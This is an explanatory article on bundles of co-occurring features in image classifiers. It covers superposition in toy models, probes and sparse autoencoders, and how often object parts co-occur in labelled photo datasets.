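# Bundles of co-occurring features in image classifiers

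## What is a bundle of co-occurring features?

A bundle of co-occurring features is a group of visual properties that tend to appear in the same images, such as fur, ears and eyes in photographs of animals, or corners, windows and doors in photographs of buildings. The term is used in research on how neural networks represent their inputs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) used it while studying very small networks trained on artificial data. The paper offered the animals and buildings as an illustration and did not test whether any real image classifier works that way.

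### What an image classifier computes

An image classifier takes the numbers that make up a picture and returns a score for each label. The label with the highest score is its answer. In a convolutional network, the design that dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, the basic part is the filter, a small block of adjustable numbers called weights. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), gives a small example. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three numbers per pixel, so a filter that covers 5 by 5 pixels has 75 weights. At each position, the layer multiplies the numbers under the filter by the matching weights, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. Sliding the filter across the image gives a 28 by 28 grid of results, called an activation map, and six filters give six maps. The ReLU function then replaces every negative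 value with zero.

The next layer does the same to the six maps, so its filters combine the outputs of earlier filters. After several such layers, a final layer takes weighted sums to produce the scores. Training sets the weights by adjusting them in small steps to reduce errors on labelled images.

First-layer filters tend to respond to edges and opposing colours, and deeper ones to larger structures such as eyes or letters. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) traced this progression through one network, from corners in layer 2 to dog faces and birds' legs in layer 4 and whole objects in layer 5. One layer-5 map responded to grass in the background, though the image patches that activated it most seemed at first to have little in common.

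Since 2021 a different design, the vision transformer, has largely taken over. It cuts the image into square patches, keeps a list of numbers for each patch and mixes information between patches in every layer. The definitions that follow apply to both designs.

### Neurons, features and directions

A neuron is one output channel of a layer, such as one of the six maps above, and its activation measures how strongly it responds. A feature is a property of the input, such as "fur is present", that the network represents internally. In the simplest case, each feature has its own neuron. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes many such neurons in InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier, including curve detectors and a detector for dog heads in any pose. It also describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to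 several unrelated features is called polysemantic.

Because of such neurons, researchers usually describe features as directions. A layer with 100 neurons turns each input into a list of 100 activations, which is a point in a 100-dimensional space. A feature direction is a vector in that space, and the activations move further along it when the feature is more strongly present. If fur is present at strength 0.8 and ears at 0.3, the activations are 0.8 times the fur direction plus 0.3 times the ear direction. A neuron in the next layer can read out fur by taking the dot product of the activations with the fur direction, since neurons already compute weighted sums of this kind. A feature with its own neuron is the special case in which the direction lies along one axis.

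The definition of a feature is not fully settled. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and use the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They concede that this is slightly circular. On their view, cat and car are two features, while "cat plus car" is a mixture. This distinction is harder to draw for bundles. If fur and ears always appeared together in the data, there would be little reason to call "fur plus ears" a mixture rather than a feature.

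### Superposition, interference and sparsity

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap. For example, a layer with two neurons could represent five features using directions of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle in the order fur, window, ears, door, wheel. The table gives the dot-product readout of each feature for three images, with every feature that is present at full strength.

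| Present in the image | Fur | Window | Ears | Door | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Fur and window | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| Fur and ears | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Interference is the effect of one active feature on the readout of another. When only fur is active, interference does little harm, because ReLU removes the negative values and a slightly negative bias removes the two readings of 0.31. Fur and a window can still be read out together, though their values are somewhat too high. Fur and ears can't be read out correctly together, because their directions add up to 0.62 times the window direction. An animal with fur and ears therefore produces the same two activations as a faint window.

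How much this matters depends on how often features coincide, which depends on their sparsity, or how often each is absent. If each of the five features is present in 5 percent of images, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about 2 percent of images. If each is present in half of the images, two or more coincide in 81 percent. Elhage and colleagues trained a two-dimensional network on five features of unequal importance. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it represented four, in opposite pairs. When each was absent 90 percent of the time, it represented all five, as a pentagon. This matters less in wider layers, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

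Olah and colleagues found what looks like the same thing in InceptionV1. One layer contains a neuron that detects cars, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They propose that later layers can still recover the dog feature accurately as long as cars and dogs do not appear together. If that is right, the error an overlap causes depends on which features appear in the same image as well as on how rare each one is.

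### The animal and building passage

The 2 percent figure above assumed independent features, as did most of the experiments in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Elhage and colleagues thought correlation was essential to understanding superposition in real neural networks, and they needed artificial data with correlated features. They introduce the idea with "a highly idealized version of what might happen in an image classifier", which has one bundle of features for identifying animals (fur, ears, eyes) and another for identifying buildings (corners, windows, doors). Features from the same bundle are likely to appear together.

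The passage motivates a rule for generating data. In the ordinary version of the paper's data, each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, with a separate draw for every feature. For a bundle, also called a correlated feature set, a single draw determines whether all the members are zero, but their strengths are still drawn separately. If S is 0.9, the whole animal bundle is zero in nine inputs out of ten, and the tenth might have fur at 0.8, ears at 0.3 and eyes at 0.6. Fur and ears are then both nonzero in 10 percent of inputs, compared with 1 percent under independent draws. The correlation between their values is only about 0.73, because their strengths vary independently when the bundle is active.

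A companion rule produces anticorrelated features, which never appear together. With probability S, every feature in the set is zero; otherwise, one randomly selected feature takes a value. The animal and building bundles can appear together because each has its own independent draw. When S is 0.9, one input in a hundred contains both.

The rule leaves out much of what is in the picture. Features that were likely to appear together now always do. The data contain no pixels or labels, and the small network learns to compress and rebuild a list of numbers, not to classify images. The data also have no positions, which is easy to overlook because "together" can mean in the same photograph or at the same spot in it. Elhage and colleagues use the second meaning when they defend their assumption of sparsity by noting that most positions in an image contain no dog head. In that sense, an ear and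 a paw could appear in all the same photographs but rarely occur together.

The passage is an idealisation, and the paper presents it as one. The paper says that some of its results, such as the existence of polysemantic neurons, should carry over to real networks, but it calls the results on geometry "much more uncertain". The results on bundles are about geometry, because they show that the small networks arranged bundled features differently from independent ones. Since then, correlated features have received less attention than uncorrelated ones. However, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Mediano, 2026) reports that interference can help a network, rather than only adding noise, when features are correlated the way words are in internet text.

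### Four claims in one picture

Read as a description of a real classifier, the picture makes four claims at once.

1. Co-occurrence: the features appear together in images.
2. Detection: the network has detectors for them.
3. Arrangement: the network stores co-occurring features in a particular geometric arrangement.
4. Joint use: the classifier uses them together to choose a label.

Each of these claims can be true without the next one being true, but it is easy to assume the next one follows. The phrase "used to identify animals", for example, already assumes that the features are used together.

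Suppose a classifier has two labels, dog and house. Every dog photograph in its training set shows fur and ears, and no house photograph shows either, so the two features co-occur perfectly. Training could still produce a network that detects fur but not ears, because fur alone separates the two labels. An investigator might not notice the missing ear detector, since the fur neuron would be active on every photograph that contains ears. Olah and colleagues raise a similar worry about comparisons between networks, where a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector can be highly correlated but still be importantly different features.

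Suppose the network has detectors for fur, ears, windows and doors in a layer with hundreds of neurons. The layer has enough room for all four directions to lie at right angles to one another. The network can still detect each feature, but the angle between fur and ears is the same as the angle between fur and doors, so nothing in the arrangement marks fur and ears as a pair.

Shrinking the layer to two neurons makes it possible to arrange the features in a way that reflects the bundles. Suppose fur is at (1, 0), ears at (0, 1), windows at (−1, 0) and doors at (0, −1). Features that appear in the same photograph then don't interfere with each other, and only features that never appear together overlap. But if the final layer computes the dog score as three times the first activation and the house score as minus three times that activation, the ear direction contributes nothing to either score.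 Deleting it would leave every label unchanged, so the features can be arranged this way without being used together.

The claims also call for different evidence. Counting objects and parts in labelled photographs can establish co-occurrence without a network. Testing detection requires comparing a network's activations with what is in the image. Testing arrangement requires finding the feature directions and measuring the angles between them. Testing joint use requires an intervention, such as changing one feature inside the network and checking whether the scores change.

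### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Researchers get most of the feature directions in this kind of work from two tools. One is the probe, a simple classifier, usually a single weighted sum with a threshold, trained on a network's activations to detect a labelled concept. To probe for fur, they run images with and without fur through the network, record the activations of one layer and fit the weights that best separate the two groups. These weights give a candidate direction. An accurate probe shows that the layer contains the information in a form the next layer could read in one step, but not whether the network does read it.

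A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Training adjusts the dictionary until the sums come close to the original activations. The variant used in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) scores every dictionary entry against the activations, keeps the k highest scores, sets the rest to zero and rebuilds the activations from the remaining entries. People then name an entry by looking at the images that activate it.

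There is reason to take these entries seriously. The same study covered every layer of three vision transformers, and its authors annotated about 6,600 entries by hand, from colours and lines in early layers to object parts and objects in later ones. One entry responds to the foreheads of various animals. In a blind comparison, the authors and 16 participants from outside the field found the entries easier to interpret than neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used the method to find detectors for curve orientations with no dedicated neuron. Human judgements of interpretability are subjective, but toy models allow a stricter test because their true features are known. In such models, *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) found that dictionary entries tracked the true features more closely than neurons did.

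Bundles make both probes and dictionaries hard to interpret. A probe for ears can score well by detecting fur, and a dictionary entry that is active on every animal may represent one feature or several.

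## Do the parts of animals and of buildings appear together in photographs?

The parts of animals and of buildings mostly do appear together in photographs, though less dependably than in the toy data, where a bundle's features are either all present or all absent. The psychologists Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) made a similar claim about objects in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*. They argued that certain attributes of real things tend to occur together. For example, creatures with feathers are more likely to have wings than creatures with fur are. As a working assumption, they proposed that the world contains "information-rich bundles" of attributes, and that people draw the boundaries of everyday categories such as chair and car around these bundles.

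In one study, researchers gave 200 psychology students the names of objects at three levels of generality, such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair, and asked them to list each object's attributes. Each name went to 20 students, and an attribute counted if at least six of them listed it. As a check, the researchers also collected lists for objects that people could see. Such lists mostly record what people know about a category, and much of that never shows in a picture. Tversky and Hemenway, in *Objects, parts, and categories*, point out that having a beak goes with having wings, but also with eating worms and building nests. The lists also don't establish whether the parts appear together in photographs, since a photograph of an eagle may show only its head.

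### Windows and doors

The data are better for the parts of buildings than for the parts of animals. Greene (2013), in *Statistics of high-level scene context*, used 3,499 photographs of 16 kinds of scene, from bathrooms to mountains, in which four people had labelled 48,167 objects. Windows appear in 821 of the photographs (23 percent) and doors in 488 (14 percent).

Two measures describe how strongly such a pair goes together. The conditional probability P(door | window) is the share of photographs with a window that also contain a door. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two things appear together with how often they would if they were independent:

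PMI(a, b) = log₂ [ P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

A PMI of zero means independence, and each additional bit doubles the rate of joint appearance relative to chance. For a toy bundle that is present in 10 percent of inputs, the conditional probability is 1 in both directions and the PMI is log₂(0.1 / 0.01), or about 3.3 bits.

In the city-centre photographs, 89 percent contain a window and 72 percent contain a door. Greene does not report how many contain both, but the share must be between 61 percent (0.89 + 0.72 − 1) and 72 percent.

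| City-centre photographs | Both present | P(door given window) | P(window given door) | PMI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible overlap | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.85 | −0.07 |
| Independence | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Largest possible overlap | 0.72 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

The PMI is near zero whichever row is closest to the truth. Windows are so common in city centres that knowing a photograph contains one barely changes the probability that it also contains a door. The correlation comes from mixing city centres with other kinds of scene. Adding an equal number of forest photographs with no windows or doors halves the share with a window, the share with a door and the share with both, so the PMI rises by exactly one bit, even though the city photographs haven't changed.

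Windows and doors form a bundle, then, largely because some kinds of photograph are more likely than others to contain them. This is fairly close to the toy rule, in which one random draw switches the whole bundle on, except that only 89 percent of the city-centre photographs contain windows and 72 percent contain doors. Over Greene's whole collection, a window and a door would appear together by chance in about 115 photographs. The most photographs that could contain both is 488, which would give a PMI of 2.1 bits.

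Larger groups recur too. In *Neural Motifs*, Zellers, Yatskar and colleagues (2017) searched about 100,000 annotated photographs for combinations of labels at least ten times more likely to occur together than apart. A ratio of ten is again 3.3 bits. One group they found was an elephant's head, leg, trunk and ear, which is the kind of bundle in the original illustration. More than half of the photographs contained a recurring pattern with at least two relations, but this overstates how common bundles of parts are, because the patterns also include repetitions of one relation, such as eight flowers in a vase.

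*You shall know an object by the company it keeps* describes a way to turn the counts into a map by listing the photographs each object appears in and compressing the lists so that objects from similar photographs lie close together. Co-occurrence of this kind also seems to matter for human vision. In *Object representations in the human brain reflect the co-occurrence statistics of vision and language*, Bonner and Epstein (2021) learned a model of object co-occurrence from annotated scenes and compared it with brain scans of people looking at single objects. The model predicted responses in regions that specialise in scenes, which suggests that the regularities are not only an accident of labelling.

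### Fur, ears and eyes

The evidence on animals is weaker, partly because some of the best-known data describe species, not photographs. Animals with Attributes 2, which *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) introduced, has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes. The attributes are assigned to the class, so every photograph of an animal gets the same list, and a dog seen from behind still counts as having eyes. These labels can show that two attributes go together across species, but not that both are visible in the same photograph. *A Large-scale Attribute Dataset for Zero-shot Learning* (2018) labelled 20 photographs per class individually and averaged the results, so its labels at least start from what is in the picture.

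*PartImageNet* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives more direct evidence because it outlines the visible parts in 24,095 photographs from 158 classes of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs widely used to train classifiers. For four-legged animals, annotators could mark the head, body, feet and tail. Across all classes, 58 percent of photographs have three to six marked parts and 22 percent have only one or two. Some of the 22 percent show things with only two parts to mark, such as snakes (head and body) and bottles (body and mouth). However, He and colleagues removed photographs in which an obstruction or an awkward viewpoint left no suitable parts to mark, so the collection favours animals whose parts are in view.

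Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, extended part labels to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with 100 photographs per class. They report that 46 percent of photographs have only one or two part masks, even though they aimed for roughly three to eight kinds of part per class. But the dataset has 406,364 masks in 100,000 photographs, or about four per photograph, which is more than the published distribution allows. The distribution may count kinds of part, so that four feet count once. Even then, the 46 percent includes objects that have few parts to begin with, so it doesn't measure how often parts are hidden.

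It is clearer why parts are missing from photographs than how often they are missing. Chen, Mottaghi and colleagues (2014), in *Detect What You Can*, labelled body parts for the six animals in PASCAL VOC, an older collection of photographs. Their detection system located a torso for 63 percent of birds but legs for only 2.4 percent. These figures measure what a 2014 detector found, not what was visible, but Chen and colleagues think legs scored low probably because they are often cropped out, hidden or tiny. *Objects as context for detecting their semantic parts* (2017) also left bird eyes out of its experiments because they averaged 15 pixels or less across.

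There is good evidence that several parts of an animal tend to be visible at once, but none of these figures measures how often fur, ears and eyes appear together. PartImageNet has no separate label for any of the three, because it labels an ear, for example, as part of the head.

### Uneven, nested and overlapping bundles

Real bundles also differ from the toy version in their structure. For example, a door is stronger evidence of a building than a building is of a visible door. In Greene's city-centre photographs, 94 percent contain a building. At least 92 percent of those with a door also contain a building, while at most 77 percent of those with a building contain a door. Over the whole collection, by Bayes' rule, a photograph with a door is 2.3 times (1,139 / 488) as likely to contain a building as a photograph with a building is to contain a door, regardless of how often the two appear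 together.

Whether a building's parts are labelled along with it depends a lot on distance. To the nearest percent, every street scene has a labelled building, but doors are not among the ten most common objects, so they are labelled in at most 23 percent of street scenes. Windows are also missing from the top ten for skyscraper photographs, so they are labelled in at most 8 percent of those. The annotators labelled individual objects only where size allowed, and most of the skyscrapers' windows were probably too small.

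Doors are also an imperfect sign that a building is in view. They appear in 76 percent of corridor photographs, where the building is rarely labelled because the photographer is standing inside it. Rosch and colleagues called the probability of a category given an attribute "cue validity", which falls when the attribute also appears in other categories.

Perfect co-occurrence, which the toy rule requires, is rare. Greene's collection has 617 labels, and only 9 percent of the possible pairings occur. In 8 percent of the observed pairings, the two objects always appear together, but most of these pairings include a label that occurs just once. Excluding them leaves 254 pairings, or 0.73 percent of all those observed.

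Missing labels make the correlations look weaker than they are. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes a collection of about 25,000 scenes with 476 kinds of part, 79 of them for buildings. The annotator marked parts exhaustively in the 2,000 validation photographs but not in the 20,210 training photographs. Leaves are among the least common labelled parts of trees, mostly because of how the photographs were labelled. Someone who computes co-occurrence from the training photographs and treats every unlabelled door as absent will underestimate how often doors appear with other parts.

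Bundles can also be nested. Of the six animal groups in PartImageNet, all have labels for a head and a body, all except snakes have one for a tail, and only birds have one for wings. These labels can be made more specific, from the head of a four-legged animal to a dog's head to the head of a Gordon setter. Buildings have a similar hierarchy. ADE20K includes knobs that are parts of doors that are parts of cabinets, and *Visual Recognition by Request* (2022) lists windows among the parts of doors. A single on-off draw can't reproduce this nesting, which would take one draw for "animal", another for "dog" if the first comes up, and so on.

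Finally, bundles share members. The part lists that *OV-PARTS* (2023) takes from ADE20K include doors for cars, buses, ovens, refrigerators and bookcases, and windows for cars, buses and microwaves. A shared word doesn't guarantee a shared visual feature, since an oven door looks little like a front door. People may also sort animals in more than one way, by ancestry or by ecological niche, as Shafto, Kemp and colleagues note in *Learning Cross-cutting Systems of Categories*. In their model, each way of sorting accounts for a different subset of the features.

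The animal and building bundles also depend on each other, unlike in the toy data. People have eyes and ears, and 54 percent of Greene's street scenes contain a person. Practically all the street scenes contain a building, so the two bundles appear together in about half of them. Cows appear only in open country, where 17 percent of photographs contain a building, compared with 33 percent overall. The two bundles may therefore appear together more often than chance for people and less often for cows.

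How far this applies to a classifier's training set is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues count 1.7 object classes per photograph in ImageNet, compared with about ten in ADE20K. The ImageNet figure is too low because the labels are sparse, but ImageNet photographs do tend to be simpler. Parts of one object should still appear together in them, while parts of different objects will do so less often than in street scenes.

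### Same photograph or same patch

The counts above all use the whole photograph as the unit, but a convolutional network's early layers respond to small regions. In a made-up photograph of a dog, cut into 196 square patches, fur appears in 80 patches, ears in six and eyes in two. Four of the ear patches also contain fur, and none of the six contains an eye.

| Unit of counting | P(ears given fur) | P(fur given ears) | P(eyes given ears) |
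|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Patch | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0 |

The three features form a perfect bundle when counted by photograph. When they are counted by patch, most patches with ears also have fur, but few patches with fur have ears, and no patch has both ears and eyes. In the terms of the toy models, ears and eyes are correlated across photographs but anticorrelated across patches of the same photographs.

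In the labelled collection ADE20K, parts cover about 10 percent of the pixels on average, so most small regions contain no labelled part, let alone two. The annotation rules of PartImageNet++ allow masks to overlap only when one part belongs to another, as a horn belongs to a head. A head and a body can therefore appear together in thousands of photographs without sharing a pixel, while every pixel of a horn is also labelled as part of the head.

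Which count to use depends on the layer. A 5-by-5-pixel filter in the first layer might cover only the edge of a dog's ear, while the final scores depend on the whole photograph. Ears and eyes can therefore be almost mutually exclusive in the first few layers but form a bundle in the last.

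## How does a small model store features that always appear together?

When features always appear together, a small model stores them at right angles to each other if it has room. With less room it stores them side by side, and with less still it merges them into a single direction. Elhage and colleagues found this pattern by training tiny networks on artificial data in which bundled features always appeared together, which rarely happens in photographs. Features that never appear together tend to point in opposite directions. Training usually arrives at the arrangement with the lower error, and a short calculation explains most of the pattern.

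### The model and its data

The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. The network compresses it into a hidden layer h of m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild the original list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W has one column per feature, and the column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i in the hidden layer. The same matrix, transposed, reads the features back out, and b adds a bias to each. For a single feature, the readout is

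x′ᵢ = ReLU( ‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ )

The first term is the feature's own signal, and the sum is the interference from all the other features. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error, weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The ReLU lets the network store more than m features. Without it, the network could do no better than principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the m directions along which the data vary most and discards the rest.

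As before, nonzero features take values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the features in a correlated set are either all active or all zero, and at most one feature in an anticorrelated set is active. A bundle is active with probability p = 1 − S.

Bundling changes which kind of interference matters. With six independent features and p = 0.05, 88 percent of the inputs that contain anything contain exactly one feature. On those inputs, interference only affects features that are absent, and the ReLU turns any negative reading into the correct answer, zero. For one feature at full strength, the errors add up to

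Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second rises only when directions overlap positively, so opposite directions add nothing to it. If the same six features come in three correlated pairs, no input contains just one feature. Interference then also affects features that are present, and the ReLU can't restore a reading that is too low.

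### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example has two features, a and b, and a hidden layer with one number. Suppose both features are equally important, each is active with probability p, and the network has no bias. The network has three natural options.

The model can drop b by setting W = [1, 0]. The readout of b is then always zero, which adds p/3 to the loss because the average square of a uniform value is 1/3.

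The model can store the two features in opposite directions with W = [1, −1], so that the hidden number is a − b. When only one feature is active, both readouts are correct. When both are active, the readout for the larger feature is too low by the value of the smaller, and the readout for the smaller is zero. The squared errors total twice the square of the smaller value, or 1/3 on average.

The model can instead merge the two features with W = [1/√2, 1/√2]. The hidden number is then (a + b)/√2, and the model reconstructs both features as (a + b)/2. When both are active, each reconstruction is off by half the difference between them, so the squared errors add up to (a − b)²/2, or 1/12 on average. When only one is active, the model reconstructs both as half its value, and the squared errors add up to 1/6 on average.

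If a and b are independent, both are active with probability p² and exactly one is active with probability 2p(1 − p). The expected loss from merging them is therefore p²/12 + 2p(1 − p)/6 = p/3 − p²/4.

| Option | Always together | Independent | Never together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop b | p/3 | p/3 | p/3 |
| Opposite directions | p/3 | p²/3 | 0 |
| Merge | p/12 | p/3 − p²/4 | p/3 |

For a pair of features that always appear together, merging them causes a quarter as much error as dropping one. For independent features, merging is only slightly better, with an error of 0.031 compared with 0.033 for dropping when p = 0.1. This small advantage disappears if the network has a bias, because it can fill in the dropped feature with its average value, which lowers the error from dropping to p/3 − p²/4, the same as for merging. Storing the features in opposite directions is the best option for independent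 features at this p and causes no error for features that never appear together, but it is no better than dropping one if the two always appear together.

The merged direction (a + b)/√2 is the pair's first principal component. When the pair is active, this component holds seven eighths of the average squared size of the two features. Merging loses the remaining eighth, which is in the other component, (a − b)/√2.

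That loss comes from the separate strengths of the two features. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through a version in which each feature is either on or off. If the features are independent, dropping one gives a loss of p and storing them in opposite directions gives a loss of 2p², so opposite directions are better only if p is below one half. If two on-off features always appeared together, their average would equal each of them, so merging them would lose nothing and there would be no way to tell the bundle from a single feature.

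A model can also merge uncorrelated features, so a merged direction doesn't prove correlation. According to the table, merging independent features gives a lower loss than storing them in opposite directions once p exceeds 4/7. Tom McGrath of DeepMind found a similar regime when he exactly solved the two-feature model without a bias, in a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper. Both weights settle near 1/√2 when the features are dense and both important, even if they are uncorrelated.

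### Two pairs and three pairs on a circle

Elhage and colleagues then trained several models on two pairs of correlated features. Each model had two hidden dimensions, so each feature direction can be drawn as a point on a page. Only the angles between directions are meaningful in these pictures, because rotating all the directions together doesn't change the model's output.

The two features in each pair ended up at right angles, as in the earlier example with fur opposite windows and ears opposite doors. At p = 0.1, opposite features appear together in only one input in a hundred. If fur were opposite ears instead, the two would appear together in one input in ten, and going by the table, the error would be ten times as large.

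Two anticorrelated pairs gave the opposite result, with each pair on its own axis and its two members pointing in opposite directions. The network can then rebuild every input perfectly, because features that share an axis are never active together. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reports the same arrangement in a separate two-dimensional experiment. Its features were active in about half of the inputs, and the paper describes it as a little surprising that the network overlapped such common features. The calculation accounts for this, since storing features in opposite directions adds no error if they are never active together, however common each one is.

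Three correlated pairs can't all be at right angles in two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found that the six features formed a hexagon with the members of each pair next to each other. They note that six independent features do not form this arrangement. The readouts show why. Suppose the third pair is wheels and headlights, and the six directions have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart in the order of the columns.

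| Present | Fur | Ears | Windows | Doors | Wheels | Headlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur only | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fur and ears | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

When fur appears alone, it causes false readings for both of its neighbours. Inputs with a single feature would be the most common kind if the features were independent, but they never occur in the correlated data. When fur and ears are equally strong, their effects on windows and headlights cancel, and the ReLU removes the negative readings for doors and wheels. The only remaining error is that fur and ears read too high, and using slightly shorter directions corrects this.

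If fur and ears differ in strength, some error remains. When the squared length of each direction is reduced to 2/3, the total squared error averages 1/18 each time one pair is active. Merging every pair and placing the three merged directions 120 degrees apart would raise that average to 1/12. The hexagon is therefore better than merging as long as different pairs are rarely active at the same time.

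Positive interference between neighbouring features is less harmful than negative interference would be, because features in opposite directions cancel each other out. Two features that raise each other's readings can both still be detected, and shortening their directions removes part of the error.

### Merging as the pairs become more common

The hexagon's advantage depends on only one pair being active at a time. When each of the three pairs is active with probability 0.05, only 5 percent of non-empty inputs contain more than one pair. At a probability of 0.5, 57 percent do. Elhage and colleagues varied this probability and recorded which pairs "collapsed", meaning that the two features merged into their principal component.

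| Probability that a pair is active (approximate) | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | Hexagon, nothing merged |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | One pair merged |
| 0.15 to 0.20 | Two pairs merged |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | All three pairs merged |
| Above 0.50 | Closest to PCA |

The intermediate rows are the most informative for the animal and building picture. The three pairs follow the same statistical rule, yet the same network can merge one pair and store the features of the others separately. One merged bundle would therefore be weak evidence of how a network stores the rest.

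Elhage and colleagues conclude that PCA and superposition are complementary strategies. Stronger correlation favours PCA, greater sparsity favours superposition, and data with both produce a mixture. However, PCA loses a good deal of information in this data because the differences within a pair also vary considerably. Prieto and colleagues point out in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that PCA places both members of a correlated pair at the same point, which makes them indistinguishable.

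In the earlier experiment with three pairs, the features in a pair sometimes merged when they shouldn't have, which Elhage and colleagues attributed to a failure of optimisation. Two-dimensional models are hard to train, and in a related experiment they fitted each model several times and kept the fit with the lowest loss.

### How two bundles of three separate during training

A network can also merge features temporarily during training. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with three hidden dimensions on two correlated sets of three features, the same sizes as the animal and building bundles in the original illustration. The loss fell in distinct phases, and in each phase the six feature directions moved in a recognisable way.

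The network first learned a linear solution similar to PCA's. For this data, the two strongest principal components are the sums of the two bundles. If p is 0.1, each sum varies about nine times as much as any contrast within a bundle, such as fur minus ears. Learning roughly "animal" and "building" therefore reduces the error fastest, while distinguishing fur, ears and eyes from one another reduces it less.

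The directions later separated to form an octahedron, which has eight triangular faces and six corners. Each corner was a feature, and opposite corners belonged to different bundles. The three animal features were therefore at the corners of one face, with their directions at right angles to each other, and the three building features were at the corners of the opposite face. This is the three-dimensional version of the arrangement for two pairs in two dimensions.

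The route varied between runs. Some went directly to an antiprism, a shape made of two triangles with one twisted relative to the other, and others formed opposite pairs along the way. But training seemed to tend strongly toward the octahedron. Elhage and colleagues relate the early phase to an earlier theorem that two-layer networks first learn a linear approximation to their task, though their data don't exactly meet its conditions. They also cite a study of hierarchical features in which directions split in much the same way.

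It follows that a merged bundle may mean that a network ran out of room, or only that its training stopped too soon.

### A local orthogonal basis

To test whether the preference for right angles holds in a larger model, Elhage and colleagues trained one with ten hidden dimensions on two correlated sets of ten features. Twenty directions can't all be at right angles in ten dimensions, so the network has to use superposition. Within each set, however, the ten directions were nearly perpendicular to one another, so each set had its own almost complete set of axes in the same ten dimensions.

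Elhage and colleagues call a bundle's set of nearly orthogonal directions a "local almost-orthogonal basis". When an input activates only the animal bundle, its features barely interfere with each other, even though their directions overlap with those of building features. They compare this arrangement to earlier work on storing several independent models in one set of weights.

If the result held in real networks, they write, researchers could assume "local non-superposition" for some narrow kinds of input. For photographs of animals only, for example, researchers could treat the active features as if they were not in superposition and use methods such as PCA, which are hard to justify when features are in superposition.

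This would help, but it wouldn't be enough to find the individual features. PCA separates directions by how much the data vary along them. In the toy data, all ten features of an active bundle vary independently and by the same amount. If their directions are perpendicular and equally long, the activations vary equally in every direction, so PCA can't pick out the fur direction. PCA could recover fur and ears separately only if their strengths varied by different amounts.

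Elhage and colleagues raise a different objection themselves. They ultimately want to make claims about a model's safety that hold for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. A description that is valid only while one bundle is active seems unlikely to support such claims.

### Do separately trained models agree?

Elhage and colleagues had a practical reason to study correlation. If networks grouped features into polysemantic neurons at random, researchers could spot those neurons by comparing several networks, because the groupings would differ. But if correlations determine the groupings, different networks may share them, in which case the comparison would fail.

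*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained ten small models on each kind of data, computed the cosine similarity between each pair of class directions in each model, and correlated these values across models. A correlation of 1 means two models have the same pattern of angles, and a correlation near 0 means their patterns are unrelated.

| Class directions and dimensions | Uncorrelated | Correlated in pairs | Correlated globally |
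|---|---|---|---|
| 6 in 2 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 in 10 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 in 30 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Correlation makes the arrangements more alike, but pairs have only a modest effect in the larger models. This is probably because each of the 90 directions makes 89 angles with the others, and a pairing constrains only one of them. For example, a pairing may fix fur and ears at right angles without determining which building feature is opposite fur.

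### How far the results reach

The models have two to ten hidden dimensions, while a layer of an image classifier has hundreds. Outside researchers replicated several of the paper's other experiments, but none of the comments published with the paper specifically reports replicating the experiments on correlated sets.

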